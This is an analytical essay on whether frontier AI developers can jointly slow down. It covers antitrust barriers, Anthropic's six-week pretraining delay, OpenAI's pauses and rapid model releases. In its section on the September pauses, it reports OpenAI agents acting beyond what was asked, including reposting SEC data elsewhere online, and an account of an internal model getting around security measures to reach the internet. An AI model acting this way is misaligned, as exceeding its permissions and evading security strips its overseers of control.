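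Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he thought Amodei was disqualified from setting the industry's pace because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. As the leader, Anthropic would benefit most from a slowdown that kept every company in its current position.

Anthropic announced its delay in training only after the share sale, so the announcement could not reduce the money it raised.

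### The law against agreements

Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a pact to hold back better models could look like one. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI independently decides to do the same, there is normally no violation, because neither has promised the other anything. But the companies take a legal risk if they exchange the promises that would let each rely on the others.

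OpenAI put the antitrust question to Congress, and subscribers brought an antitrust lawsuit. An agreed delay could make a service less valuable to its subscribers. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and the delay makes it worth $2 a month less to each of them for two months. Together they lose $40 million in value, even if the delay also makes them safer.

Good intentions may be a poor defence for AI developers who agree to slow down. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that anyone who thought it too dangerous in a particular industry should ask Congress for an exception. The developers would be making much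 the same argument as the engineers, so a question to Congress was a sensible step.

An exception would raise the problem of who designs it. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies would write the rules. Even well-meant rules can favour large companies. If a team of embedded evaluators costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, and 10% for one that earns $100 million. Congress could reduce this advantage by requiring evaluators only for the most capable models, or by paying for them itself.

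### From promises to new models

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done things nobody asked for while searching US government websites. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Condon reports that hours later the company paused training its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again.

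Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives a different trigger for the September pause, reporting that an internal model got around security measures to reach the internet. By either account, OpenAI again paused because of its own models' behaviour, two weeks after its chief executive had endorsed a slower pace. Its condition for resuming also concerned safeguards and did not mention rivals, so it was stricter than a promise to wait only as long as others do, though OpenAI decides when it is confident enough.

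Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. Google DeepMind released two versions of Gemini 4 three weeks apart, Carbon on 28 October and Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, headlined its November assessment of Neon "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence". According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic released both models on 9 November. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

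These releases don't prove that the leaders were insincere in September. Developers had probably done much of the work on these models by then, and Altman had already warned that a pause in training affects later releases. A slowdown that began in September might not become visible until the following spring. But the endorsements didn't stop any of the companies from releasing the models they had ready.

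Development may have been speeding up, since Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. A week earlier, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that developers should put off training a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). Recommending a rule for all developers, as he did, is easier than announcing that one's own company will follow it.

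### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, went further than anything the four leaders had offered in September. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He also says that no incident prompted the decision.

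*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Its existing models stayed on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to other work, including alignment. Those transfers are harder to fake than a start date, and if the employees stay in their new jobs, the delay will continue to slow Anthropic's work on capabilities after January.

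A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks refining them. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Embedded evaluators could determine whether the pause was real if they could see when Anthropic had originally planned to start its next pretraining run and how it used its computers during the pause.

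The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

The waiting period costs less time than it seems to. Suppose the next research project would take 100 days with the old model, and the new one doubles the speed of the work. Using the new model from the start, the researchers finish in 50 days. If they wait, they do 14 days' worth of work with the old model and the remaining 86 in 43 days, so they finish after 57. The delay is therefore seven days. In general, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast, the delay is

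14 × (1 − 1/s) days

which can never exceed 14, however fast the new model is. A fixed wait would therefore do little to restrain the sudden acceleration that Amodei fears most.

Six weeks is a serious sacrifice for a company whose American rivals are, by Amodei's estimate, rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. Yet it is only about 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk. AI has also sped up the work being delayed. If a project that used to take 24 weeks now takes 12, a six-week delay brings it only to 18. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, six weeks of better work may not help much.

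### Why not stop altogether?

Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". RogerDearnaley, another of StanislavKrym's readers, gives a simple version of the reasoning. Suppose Anthropic believes that powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of winning the race, the chance of a good outcome is 68% if it stays in and 60% if it drops out.

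But every developer can believe this about itself, and all four would then carry on, although only one of them can be the safest. A joint slowdown might raise the chance to 90% whoever won, but no company can bring one about by reasoning about its own choice alone. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic's presence does not affect the others' speed. Amodei admits that it does, since his race to the top works best for a leading company, and "being ahead also accelerates the field".

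On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable AI should become compared with people, and propose a starting point for shared safety standards. They also write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Both companies had now proposed common rules, which made an agreement easier to imagine, but they had not agreed on a common limit.

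Amodei now also wanted federal safety law to be mainly a "floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. The draft bill his company circulated in the autumn would have overridden several state laws. This change fits the view that critics and voters can limit what a leading company asks for, but the company's next draft bill will be better evidence of this than an essay.

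### What to look for by mid-2027

Each of the four positions implies something different about what should happen after the delay.

| Position | What it predicts by mid-2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection produces harm and preserves its rules | Rivals carry on, and Anthropic doesn't repeat its delay | Rivals make similar delays without an accident or a law forcing them to |
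| Markets punish haste | Careful developers keep or gain customers | Rivals win many customers from Anthropic because they didn't wait |
| Powerful actors choose the rules | Any new law suits the largest developers | Congress passes strict rules that the largest developers oppose |
| Competitors can agree on better rules | The companies adopt a common standard that outsiders can check | They can legally agree, but still don't, or break the agreement without consequences |

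If Anthropic's security and alignment still fall short of its new standard in January and it waits longer, that will be the first sign that the standard is restraining it. If it starts on schedule, outsiders will need the evaluators' judgement to know whether it met the standard or only waited out the six weeks.

Customers will take longer to react. Anthropic's current models remain available, so few people have a reason to leave in December. Any loss should appear around when the delayed model would have come out and rivals have something better to sell. Even then, some customers will switch because of price or a contract dispute. Programmers who use several companies' models would be a good group to watch, since they can switch quickly and usually notice which model is best.

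A rival's pause should count as matching Anthropic's only if the rival had no recent accident and wasn't short of computing power. Neither of OpenAI's pauses qualifies. Google would be the most informative case, because it has been releasing models quickly and Hassabis has endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan. If Google delayed a model for six weeks and let evaluators confirm the reason, the claim that selection overrides its leaders' wishes would look much weaker.

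If no rival follows, the pessimists won't necessarily be right, because companies may be avoiding an agreement for fear of antitrust lawsuits. An exemption from Congress would show whether they feared lawsuits or losing the race. Companies that feared only lawsuits would start negotiating soon after getting the exemption, while those that feared losing the race would find another reason to wait.
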